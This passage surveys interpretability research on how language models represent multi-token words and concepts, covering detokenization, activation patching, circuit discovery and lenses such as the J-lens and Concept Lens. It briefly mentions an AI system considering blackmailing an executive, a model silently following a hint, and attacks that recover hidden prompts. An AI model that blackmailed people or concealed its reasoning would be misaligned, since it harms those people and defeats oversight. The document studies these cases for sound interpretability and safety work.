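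Kaplan and colleagues describe a model as assembling a word from its tokens in two stages. In two-token words, the last token attends strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and then this attention falls by up to 90%. After that, the MLPs supply a representation of the whole word. To test the second stage, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed only the MLP outputs that matched the full word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the last token fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. When country names were split in two, removing the matching outputs cut the model's accuracy on capital cities from 88% to 41%, while random removals cut it to 74%.

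For one small model, the weights alone explain part of the first stage. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into six terms. One of them depends on the two tokens and hardly at all on their positions:

$$\frac{e_i\, W_h^{QK} e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j},$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, $W_h^{QK}$ combines the weights that head $h$ uses to compare them, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ come from normalisation. When the current token is `iens`, the two highest values in head 7, out of 50,257 possible earlier tokens, belong to `_sap` and `Al`, which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Two other terms favour nearby tokens, so the head tends to attend to tokens that are both close and likely to form a word. This analysis doesn't carry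 over directly to newer models, many of which handle position differently. It also doesn't explain how a model avoids merging neighbouring tokens that are separate words.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two stages by intervention. They split single-token words into pieces and compared the activation at the last piece with that of the intact word near the end of Llama-2-7b. The two activations were close for some splits, such as `po` and `or` for "poor", but far apart for others, such as `err` and `or` for "error". Both of these splits end in the same token, so the difference must come through attention.

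When Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output of the model's second layer from successful runs into failed ones, the failed runs moved 53% of the way towards the successful word. For pairs that share their first token instead, such as "folder" and "food", the same patch moved the failed runs 1% of the way, and patching that layer's MLP output moved them 53%. In ordinary two-word phrases, which need no assembly, the attention patch had about an eighth of its usual effect.

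Both stages appeared in all twelve models tested. Models with rotary position encoding, the kind Llama uses, mostly finished within one to five layers, while models that learn a vector for each absolute position took five to ten. Longer words took more layers, and information moved through their middle tokens towards the last one.

Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, Busigin and Pinter think the MLP composes the word instead of looking it up in a store. Their evidence is that the result improved gradually as they scaled the MLP's output up from zero. This is weak evidence against a lookup, because scaling a retrieved vector would also have a gradual effect. Their method also needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it provides no direct evidence about names and rare words, where an analyst most needs it.

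### Attention heads that copy whole words

If the last token of a word holds the whole word, later positions should be able to copy it from there. Researchers already knew of induction heads, which copy one token at a time. When a passage repeats, these heads attend to the token that came next the first time and make the model more likely to predict it again. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy entire words.

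Their prompts begin with random tokens followed by a multi-token concept, for example "waxwing", split into `w`, `ax` and `wing`. The prompt then repeats the random tokens and the first token of the concept. In a second version, they replaced everything before the repetition with other random tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They then took one attention head at a time and patched its output at the last repeated random token from the first version into the second. A head's concept-copying score is

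$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big[P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{unpatched}}(c_2)\big],$$

where $C$ is a set of 1,024 names and $c_2$ is the second token of a name. The choice of output matters here. At the patched position the model is about to predict `w`, and either kind of head could help with that. A head that raises the probability of `ax`, one step later, has probably carried information about the whole word.

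The heads with the highest concept scores overlapped little with those that copied single random tokens. The two groups also attended to different positions. For example, when Llama-2-7b was about to repeat "windowpane", its token-copying heads attended to `window` and its concept-copying heads to `ane`, the end of the word.

Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the top heads with their average values and asked the models to continue lists of ten words. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b did worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. It still translated without the token heads but could no longer copy nonsense. It could copy English words after either change, since either kind of head is enough to do so. An analyst who tested only English copying might have concluded that neither set of heads mattered.

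Removing 32 token heads also made the models paraphrase. Asked to copy a sentence containing "my comments to his lines", Llama-2-7b wrote "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The results were similar in OLMo-2-7b but less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

The concept heads seem to carry meaning in a form that doesn't depend on the language. Feucht and colleagues took the heads' outputs from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". The patch worked best with about 80 heads, so more than one or two heads carry the meaning.

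### Sentences and properties with no single position

By the same reasoning, a model might summarise a clause or sentence at the punctuation mark that ends it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found this for sentiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They identified a direction that separates positive from negative text and removed it while a model classified film reviews. Removing the direction everywhere eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Commas have no sentiment of their own, but removing the direction only at commas still eliminated 36%.

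Commas therefore accounted for nearly half of the effect, and the rest depended on other positions. In simpler reviews, GPT-2 used the emotional adjective and verb directly, and also collected their sentiment at a later occurrence of the word "movie". These models represent sentiment at several positions, so an analyst who examined only the adjective or only the comma would have missed much of it.

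Other models rely on punctuation much less. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on short logic problems and set activations to zero, either at the periods and question marks or everywhere else. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for the right answer. This was true of only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma.

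The GPT-2 result is less striking than it sounds because each problem ends with a question, such as "Is Harry round?", and the model probably produces its answer from the final question mark's position. In late layers, that position has to hold the answer whatever token is there. Chauhan and colleagues' separate tests fit this explanation, since the question mark alone was sufficient in each of the last five layers. Periods alone were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers.

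A second experiment gives better evidence about periods. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first period with one from a different prompt, then asked about the first sentence. DeepSeek gave the answer matching the other prompt about 20% of the time at most layers but about 60% at layer 4. The effect in GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In both models, replacing the activations at the sentence's words lost much of its effect around the same layer, as if the information had moved from the words to the period. In Gemma, replacing the activation at the period had almost no effect.

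Swapping a whole activation can't show in detail what the period encodes. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more precise intervention that edits the encoding at a period to replace one word of a five-word list, or one subject or object in a pair of clauses. Such an edit can test whether the period encodes who did what to whom or only the general topic.

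### Choosing the positions to patch

Since these results differ between models and kinds of text, an analyst should treat the last token as a first guess and test it. A reasonable order of work is:

1. Patch the last token of the phrase at every layer.
2. Patch all tokens of the phrase together, again at every layer.
3. Add the next punctuation mark and any later mention of the phrase.
4. Compare each result with the effect of patching the same number of unrelated positions.

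The sweep over layers is necessary because information moves between positions. In one test, Chauhan and colleagues patched the last word of a rule such as "If Dave is nice then he is happy". The patch changed the answer as intended about half the time in GPT-2's first layer, but only about 5% of the time by layer 6, because the model had already copied information about the original word to later positions. Patching only at layer 10 would have suggested that the word was irrelevant.

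Removing a concept usually requires more positions than reading it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave models text split into single characters and found that their activations still came to represent the original words. To test whether the models needed these representations, they removed the word's direction $w$ at every character position $j$ of the word:

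$$h_j \leftarrow h_j - (h_j^\top w)\,w.$$

This removes exactly the component along $w$ only if $w$ has length 1. They applied the removal at every layer from a chosen one to the last. Accuracy on question-answering tests fell substantially when they started in the early layers but hardly at all when they started in the late ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the words were detectable in the early layers, but removing those caused most of the drop in accuracy.

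#### Aligning phrases of different lengths

Patching requires a rule for matching positions in two prompts. Suppose an analyst wants to replace "Space Needle" with "Eiffel Tower" in "The Space Needle is in the city of". Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "Eiffel Tower" into four tokens. If it splits "Space Needle" into three, one token of "Eiffel Tower" has no counterpart, and every word after the name shifts by one position.

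The simplest solution is to use only pairs with the same number of tokens, as Tigges and colleagues did with 460 pairs of review phrases. This makes the match exact but narrows the sample. Rare names tend to have more tokens than common ones, so the pairs that remain may not be typical.

Another solution is to match the last token of each name and leave the rest alone. This fits what is known about how models assemble a phrase's meaning, and the words after the name can still be matched by counting from its end. But the positions of "Space" and the first part of "Needle" keep their old activations, and later tokens can still attend to them. The analyst can instead match as many tokens as possible from the right, or replace the leftover activations with average values. If the result depends on which rule the analyst uses, the concept probably isn't confined to the last token.

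Averaging the activations of the whole phrase is a poor choice for an intervention, although it avoids the matching problem and analysts who learn features from spans often do it. An average of four positions mixes a finished representation of the name with three partial ones. It also erases the order of the tokens, and the model may never produce such a vector. If the analyst writes the same average to every position of the phrase, later layers lose the differences between positions that attention would normally use.

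### Circuits that distinguish positions

Averaging causes a related problem in circuit search. Standard automatic methods score each connection between two components, add up its scores over all positions, and keep the connections with the highest totals. If a connection raises the score for the right answer by 5 at a person's name and lowers it by 5 at the next verb, its total is zero and the method discards it. A connection with a small effect at thirty positions can also rank above one with a large effect at a single position.

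Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Letting scores of opposite sign cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when a single method was run on different samples of the data. Adding up a connection's effects over positions, instead of taking the largest, changed 17.5% of the top connections, compared with 3.6% between samples.

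Their own method, PEAP, scores each connection separately at each position. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, it estimates the effect of patching as

$$g \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M(x),$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and the altered prompt, and $M$ is the measure of behaviour, such as the difference in logits between "Mary" and "John". The gradient makes it unnecessary to run the model once per connection. Connections inside an attention head run between positions, so for these PEAP first calculates how the head's output would change if one query, key or value vector came from the other prompt.

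To combine prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues label spans by role and call the set of labels a schema. The subject is "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague" in another prompt, and each counts as one position. To score a connection between two roles, they sum the scores for all pairs of tokens in those spans and average over the prompts.

On a task where the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt, the position-aware circuits matched the full model's answers about as often as older circuits did, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. They also needed fewer connections on the "Mary" task, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B.

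A language model can write the schemas, but the boundaries it chooses affect the result. For the year task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first put all four digits of the starting year in one span. When Haklay and colleagues told it which tokens had the largest gradients, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human experts had done. Small circuits based on this schema were more faithful to the model being studied. The split fits the task, because that model only has to write the last two digits and the prompt already gives the century.

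Every prompt that uses a schema must contain the same roles in the same order, so active and passive versions of a sentence can't share one. The method also still adds up signed scores within each span and across prompts, so positive and negative effects can cancel. A long span labelled "context" could hide the same cancellation that PEAP was meant to prevent.

### Learning which positions to change

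Haklay and colleagues' method needs someone to label the spans. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to choose the positions itself. It receives a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and two prompts, such as "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". It then selects the positions to match and a subspace, a set of directions that should represent the concept. If the rows of $R$ are those directions, the intervention at a selected position is

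$$h \leftarrow h + R^\top (R\hat{h} - Rh),$$

where $h$ comes from the prompt about Vienna and $\hat{h}$ from the one about Paris. If the choice is right, the model now completes "Vienna is in" with "France", while other facts about Vienna stay the same.

Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with RAVEL, a benchmark that measures both halves of that requirement. The older method in the table, MDAS, always intervenes at the last token of the name. All numbers are percentages of successful interventions.

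| | Target changed, MDAS | Target changed, HyperDAS | Other facts kept, MDAS | Other facts kept, HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 55.8 | 70.8 | 77.9 | 93.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 56.0 | 55.4 | 93.5 | 95.1 |
| Occupations | 50.7 | 50.4 | 88.1 | 99.1 |
| Physical objects | 85.0 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| Verbs | 74.3 | 93.0 | 79.6 | 98.9 |

MDAS averages 76.0 across its ten scores in the table. HyperDAS averages 84.7 but needs about 2.4 times the training computation. HyperDAS selected more than one token in 53% of cases, which suggests that the last token alone is often not the best choice. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, though, because HyperDAS also adapts the subspace to the concept and MDAS doesn't. For laureates and occupations, HyperDAS was no better than MDAS at changing the target.

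The positions that work well for changing an answer may also differ from those where the model normally stores the fact. For city names of three tokens, HyperDAS nearly always read the new value from the last token but wrote it to the second-to-last. A version that had to treat both prompts alike chose the last token in each and averaged only 76.9. In layer 29, HyperDAS often wrote to brackets and other formatting characters.

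### Two misleading results

If patching one token of a phrase changes nothing, the phrase may still matter, because other positions can carry the same information, as with the halves of a name in a prompt. Busigin and Pinter showed this with words split into five tokens. Corrupting the three middle positions together reduced the similarity to the intact word by as much as 21%, which was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from corrupting each position separately. The separate drops therefore add up to only about 13%, or roughly 4% each.

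If several positions in a phrase hold copies of the same concept, patching the whole phrase at once reveals this redundancy, and so does reversing the direction of the experiment. Inserting a new concept at one of these positions may be enough to change the answer, while removing the old one requires changing every copy. If the model instead has to combine pieces from several positions, removing one piece may be enough, while inserting the concept requires all of them. An analyst has much better grounds for calling the phrase irrelevant if patching all of it has no effect in either direction at any layer.

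Replacing activations at too many positions can produce a strong result without showing where the concept is. If an analyst replaces the activations at every position in a layer with those from another prompt, the rest of the network processes that other prompt, so the answer changes every time. Replacing the activations at every word of a sentence in the first layer is nearly as uninformative, because it amounts to editing the text. In late layers, replacing even one position can be uninformative, because the last position of the prompt already holds the answer.

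A version of this problem arose when training HyperDAS. The network can blend activations from several positions, and Sun and colleagues add a penalty to discourage it from matching one token to many. Without the penalty, it copied the last token of the name into most positions of the other prompt. With too strong a penalty, it mixed all the activations of a prompt together. Both versions scored about 94% on occupations when blending was allowed. When Sun and colleagues forced each position to match at most one position in the other prompt, the version with too strong a penalty failed completely, and the one without a penalty no longer performed adequately.

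An analyst without such a network can detect copying by using two prompts with different questions. Suppose the analyst patches activations from "The Eiffel Tower was completed in the year" into "The Space Needle is in the city of". If the patch transfers only the concept of the Eiffel Tower, the model should output "Paris". If it outputs "1889", the patch has also copied the question, and the analyst should patch fewer positions or move to an earlier layer.

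## Reading a multi-token concept from one activation

The logit lens ranks tokens by comparing an activation with each token's vector. Its list can therefore include "black" and "hole" but not "black hole", even if the activation represents the whole phrase.

Adding or averaging the two vectors doesn't solve this. The result loses the word order and may not represent what the phrase means. Gong and colleagues tested this with 500 words that are normally single tokens. They split each word in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and checked whether the average of the two vectors was closest to the vector for the whole word. This was true in only 23% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

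### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens works fairly well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, where the model may represent the same concept along a different direction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, who developed the Jacobian lens (J-lens) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with one matrix per layer:

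$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t \le t'}{\mathrm{mean}} \left(\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right), \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ would change the activation at position $t'$ in the last layer, $L$. $W_U$ is the unembedding. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

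The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes the current position and every later one, so the list doesn't show whether the model would write a word now or later.

The J-lens does show steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Opus 4.5 read "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens ranked 21 first, then 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the end. An older method, the tuned lens, tends to miss such steps because it is trained to match the model's final output, so it shows the answer too early. The J-lens's readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the next token.

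The vocabulary limit is clear in longer words. On a prompt about photosynthesis, the J-lens's best output was the fragment `phot`. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that a list has no structure. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three.

### Outside assessments of the Jacobian lens

Anthropic asked for a public review of the work, which compares the concepts the lens reads with the "global workspace" that some theories of consciousness propose. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) concludes that the method has found something significant inside models, whether or not the comparison holds. It reports a successful replication on Qwen3.6-27B with only 25 prompts, and rates the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than confirming them.

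The replication also shows how much a lens's output depends on the vocabulary. Qwen's tokenizer has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens ranked high on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines that might or might not be verse. No single English token expresses that idea, so a lens with an English vocabulary could at best have shown it in pieces.

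In an independent test on two much older models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one, with a near tie at the other. More data didn't change the result. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead.

The next-token result doesn't contradict Anthropic's findings. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. They regard this as a strength, because the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that best reveal the steps leading to it. The result for later tokens is harder to dismiss, since the J-lens averages over later positions. But the test didn't check whether either lens could reveal an unstated concept, which is the J-lens's purpose. The logit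 lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

Judging a lens only by the rank of the right token can be misleading. In one variant of the GPT-2 test, the J-lens appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but only because it nearly always listed commas, spaces and other common tokens. Looking at the other tokens in the list helps catch this problem.

Another outside test used the J-lens on Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for simple word statistics from the transcript, but this lead was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance. On control inputs with no hint, the lens stayed close to chance. *Anthropic's J-Lens* (2026), an engineering analysis, finds that running the lens during generation adds almost no overhead if the analyst tracks only a small set of tokens.

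### The template lens and the oracle lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions for longer concepts. For the template lens, they listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that lead up to each word and stop just before it. They ran the model on the passages, averaged the activations at the last position, and computed a vector for each word $w$:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

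Here $\mu_w$ is the average for that word, $\mu$ is the average over all words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The result is the direction that best separates texts where the model is about to write $w$ from texts where it isn't.

On 126 prompts that each require an unstated concept, the J-lens got sharply worse as the concept's token count rose from one to four, and averaging the scores of its tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. Its vectors also worked for interventions. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". After the researchers swapped the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, it answered "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for `tch` and `beeth`, the first tokens of the two names, did not have this effect.

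The template lens has some of the tuned lens's faults, because both are trained on what the model is about to write. It sometimes shows the answer before the intermediate concept, and a few words rank high on unrelated texts. The analyst must also choose the vocabulary in advance. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public release of lenses for open models, includes a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B with a vocabulary of 13,174 entries. The vocabulary includes "ice cream" and "New Zealand", but a list of that size will miss most names and technical terms.

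The oracle lens needs no list because a trained model, the oracle, generates phrases from an activation. A second model, the reconstructor, converts any phrase into a vector like those of the template lens. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when a weighted sum of its phrases' vectors comes close to the activation. In tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, these sums explained 31% of the variance in activations, after a rescaling that gives all directions equal weight.

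The oracle lens's readouts can be much more specific than the J-lens's. In a scenario where an AI system considers blackmailing an executive, the J-lens showed the fragment `black`, while the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". The reconstructor stays fixed while the oracle trains, which makes it harder for the two to settle on phrases that have little to do with the activation. Natural-language autoencoders lack this safeguard because they train both halves together.

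### Letting the model describe its own activation

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, take less preparation. The analyst inserts an activation into a new prompt that asks for a description, and the model writes one. Kaplan and colleagues used the same idea to make Llama-2-7b repeat a word from the activation of the word's last token.

A model can write a plausible phrase without using the inserted activation much. Suppose a story mentions blue bananas, and the analyst inserts the activation for "bananas" into a prompt that asks for their colour. The model may write "yellow" because bananas usually are, even if the activation contains "blue". Gong and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *Faithful-Patchscopes*, which found that familiar word associations can override information in the inserted activation, and which reduces this bias by adjusting the model's logits. Gong and colleagues also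 cite evidence from related tasks that the outcome depends on the prompt's wording and on the layer and strength of the insertion.

Phrases of several tokens make the problem worse, because once the model has written "black", it may write "hole" next without using the activation any further.

### How Concept Lens works

Gong and colleagues designed Concept Lens to separate proposing a phrase from checking it against the activation. It has four steps:

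1. Rank all tokens with an existing lens and take up to 60 of the top 100 as possible first tokens. For the event horizon prompt, one of them is "black".
2. Give the model the original prompt and one of these tokens, and let it complete a concept of at most four tokens. Keep up to 25 candidates per layer.
3. Insert each candidate into a fixed text, the carrier, which asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. Compute a vector for the candidate from the activations in the sentence about France.
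4. Compare this vector with the activation, and rank the candidates together with all the single tokens.

The third step works because attention carries information about the concept into the sentence that follows it. That sentence is the same for every candidate, so differences between the activations must come from the concept. The vector for a concept $C$ is

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big),$$

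where $h_t(C)$ is the activation at position $t$ of the sentence, $\mu_t$ is the average at that position over other concepts, and $\alpha_t$ is a weight. Gong and colleagues set the weights with 300 single-token words, for which the J-lens supplies a vector to aim at. If the carrier vector comes from a different layer than the activation $h$, they convert it to a vector with a similar effect on the final layer. The score is then proportional to

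$$\frac{N(Jv_C)}{\|N(Jv_C)\|} \cdot N(Jh),$$

where $N$ is the model's final normalisation. It depends on the direction of the concept's vector but not its length.

This procedure recovered the artificially split words far better than averaging did. In 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, the vector computed from a word's pieces, such as "air" and "port", was closest to the vector for the whole word, "airport". The test only works for words with a known single-token vector. A model has probably seen "airport" as one token many times, so reassembling it may be easier than representing a rare name.

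### Results on unstated concepts

The main test used 2,400 prompts, which GPT-5.5 wrote in pairs. Each prompt describes a concept without naming it and asks for one of its properties. Gong and colleagues ran Concept Lens with the J-lens and with the R-lens, a variant that changes how gradients pass back through the network and gives clearer readouts in early layers. The table shows how often the right concept reached the top ten, in percent.

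| Model | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template lens | J-lens, concept supplied | R-lens, concept supplied | Template lens, concept supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 | 91.9 | 95.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 | 80.2 | 90.6 | 78.6 |
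| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 80.8 |

The averages for the first three columns are 36.6%, 54.5% and 21.7%. For the last three columns, the researchers added the right concept to the candidates to test the ranking alone. Most failures of the full method therefore occur because the right concept is not among the candidates.

The template lens scores low for the same reason. Gong and colleagues gave it 38,400 entries, three times the usual number, but these included only 25.7% of the concepts in the test. When the concept was on the list, the template lens ranked it in the top ten 77% to 91% of the time. The comparison still isn't quite even when the concept is supplied, because the template lens had to rank it above tens of thousands of stored phrases, while Concept Lens had at most 25 other candidates per layer. Both also had to rank it above the single tokens. On the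 largest model, the two methods were within three points of each other.

These figures also draw on many activations rather than one, because a prompt counts as a success if the concept reaches the top ten at any layer in a band of 26 to 52 layers. When Gong and colleagues read only layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, Concept Lens found the concept in 1.1% of cases with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens. The oracle lens's output mentioned it in 2.2%. Layer 44 lies just before the layers where this model's concepts become readable, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. But an analyst who picks one layer without first testing others could easily find nothing.

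The success rate also depends on the prompt's wording. The researchers tested the J-lens on three rephrasings of 1,518 of the prompts, each ending with a request for only the answer. The success rate was 0.3% to 4.2% on Qwen3-14B, compared with 31.5% in the main test, and 43% to 56% on Gemma-3-12B. Qwen3-14B may not form the intermediate concept under those instructions, or may represent it in a way the lens can't read.

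Concept Lens takes little compute to set up once a lens exists. On Qwen3.6-27B, calibration takes at most 0.1 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and a query over 52 layers takes about four seconds. Gong and colleagues estimate that a template lens takes 20 to 30 A100-hours, plus $1,500 to $2,000 to write the passages, and that an oracle lens for a single layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 A100-hours.

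### How much of the readout comes from the prompt

The model that proposes candidates reads the original prompt, so it could solve the riddle from the text without using the activation under study. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the whole concept exactly in 89.9% of cases.

Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the first-token clue, so the model proposed concepts from the prompt alone. The R-lens version of the method then scored them as before.

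| Top-ten success (%) | Prompt and first-token clue | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 41.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.3 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.8 | 55.3 |

The average falls only from 54.5% to 47.2%, and on Qwen3.6-27B the method does better without the clue. The activation still affects the ranking, but many of the ranked phrases come from the prompt.

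A further comparison replaced the activation-based ranking with one based on how likely the model was to write each candidate, using no lens. Among prompts where the model had proposed the right concept from the text, the activation-based score ranked it in the top ten 85% to 98% of the time, compared with 71% to 88% for likelihood. The gap was 28 points on Llama-3.1-8B but no more than four on the three largest models. The activation-based score could also use the best layer for each prompt, while likelihood gave only one ranking per prompt.

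We can roughly estimate how a method would do without reading any activations by multiplying these likelihood results by the share of concepts that the model proposed from the prompt. It would succeed on about 44% of the prompts, which is more than Concept Lens achieves with the J-lens and about ten points less than it achieves with the R-lens. (The same calculation for the activation-based score gives 48%, close to the measured 47.2%, but it is off by up to eight points for individual models.) A high success rate on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method reads activations well.

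Swapping activations gives much better evidence. Gong and colleagues took pairs of prompts for which the method had already proposed both concepts, pooled the candidates, and kept every candidate's vector fixed. They then scored the pool with the activation from the other prompt in the pair. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of targets that ranked in the pool's top ten fell from 71.1% to 1.0%. On the other models, it fell from 61–88% to 4–11%. So the score depends on the activation, and a phrase can't reach the top merely because it suits the text.

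Even with the right activation, the target came first in only 5% to 13% of these cases, so an analyst should treat the top ten as hypotheses. The pairs were also a selected group. Only 98 to 204 of the 1,200 qualified, because the method had to propose both concepts without help.

In one of the method's most appealing examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and a self-contradictory one. Concept Lens ranked "youngest person" highly for the first and "contradiction between the statements" highly for the second. Gong and colleagues conclude that the model had detected the contradiction without mentioning it. But the proposer was also given the puzzle, so it could have suggested the contradiction phrase from the text alone. Scoring both phrases against both activations would show whether the difference in rankings comes from the activations.

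### Swapping one concept for another

A concept can be readable from an activation without affecting the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". The swap made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often for both tasks, although only the author question depended on it.

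Gong and colleagues ran similar swaps with the vectors from Concept Lens. While a model processed one prompt of a pair, they removed the vector for its concept from the last 12 positions and added the vector for the other prompt's concept at the last few. They counted a swap as clean if the other prompt's answer entered the top ten and the original answer dropped out. Between 16% and 59% of trials produced a clean swap, depending on the model and the lens. Removing the old concept without adding the new one rarely produced the other prompt's answer, and adding a random direction of the same strength produced almost no clean swaps.

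Template vectors gave Gong and colleagues clean swaps in only 1% to 10% of trials, although they had worked well on Claude. The two studies used different models and different versions of the template lens. Gong and colleagues also edited only the end of the prompt, while the J-lens swaps on Claude usually covered every position. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to how they applied the vectors as to the vectors themselves.

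A swap might also succeed because the new vector already contains the answer. For example, a vector for "Eiffel Tower" might include some of "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues checked for this by also swapping the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model still had to work out the answer. The random directions in Gong and colleagues' experiment don't rule this out. Their vectors may be more likely to contain the answer, because they come from activations after the model has processed the concept's name and perhaps recalled facts about it.

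### Information about several future tokens

An activation can also contain information about words the model will write several steps later. Future Lens, an early demonstration from 2023 that Gong and colleagues mention, predicted later tokens from a single activation.

Rhyming verse shows that a model can use such information. It is easier to end a line with a rhyme if you choose the rhyming word first. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night," and read the J-lens at the start of the next line. The lens showed "fight", and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they swapped the vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

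The oracle lens can produce several future tokens in order. At `for k` in a piece of code, its output included `, v in list(d.items(`, a likely continuation. At line breaks and other boundaries, its output more often described the situation. For example, just before a faulty function's return statement, it named the error that the code would cause, while the model's own continuations there were ordinary code. The exact wording of the output is less certain than its general content, because the oracle is a language model and may fill in a familiar phrase from a partial clue.

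The same caution applies to any method that decodes a phrase. If "hole" is easy to guess from "black" and the prompt, a correct readout of "black hole" is weak evidence that the activation contained more than "black". Concepts that share a first token make a better test. Gong and colleagues found 37 such pairs and counted a pair as correct only if each prompt's activation favoured its own concept. Depending on the model, 19 to 26 pairs passed. When they shuffled the vectors among the concepts for all pairs on the three smaller models, only 4 to 6 pairs passed.

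The activations therefore distinguish concepts that begin with the same token, but they may do so without encoding the second token. Prompts about black holes and black coffee also differ in topic, so an activation that encoded "black" and "astronomy" would be enough to tell them apart.

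## Recovering text from activations

Researchers use "inversion" for three tasks that turn activations into text. The tasks use different units of activations as input, and the text they produce means different things.

| Task | What the method reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery | the activations at every position in one layer | the original input |
| Sampling matching inputs | one activation or direction | other texts that produce a similar activation |
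| Description | usually one activation | statements about what the activation contains |

For the event horizon prompt, exact recovery returns the prompt word for word, without the unstated phrase "black hole". Sampling might return a different riddle about black holes. A description might state that the text is about to name part of a black hole. (Some attacks use no activations at all and recover a hidden prompt from the model's next-token probabilities over several generation steps. Their unit is the output distribution, so they don't show what any position inside the model contains.)

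### Recovering the exact input

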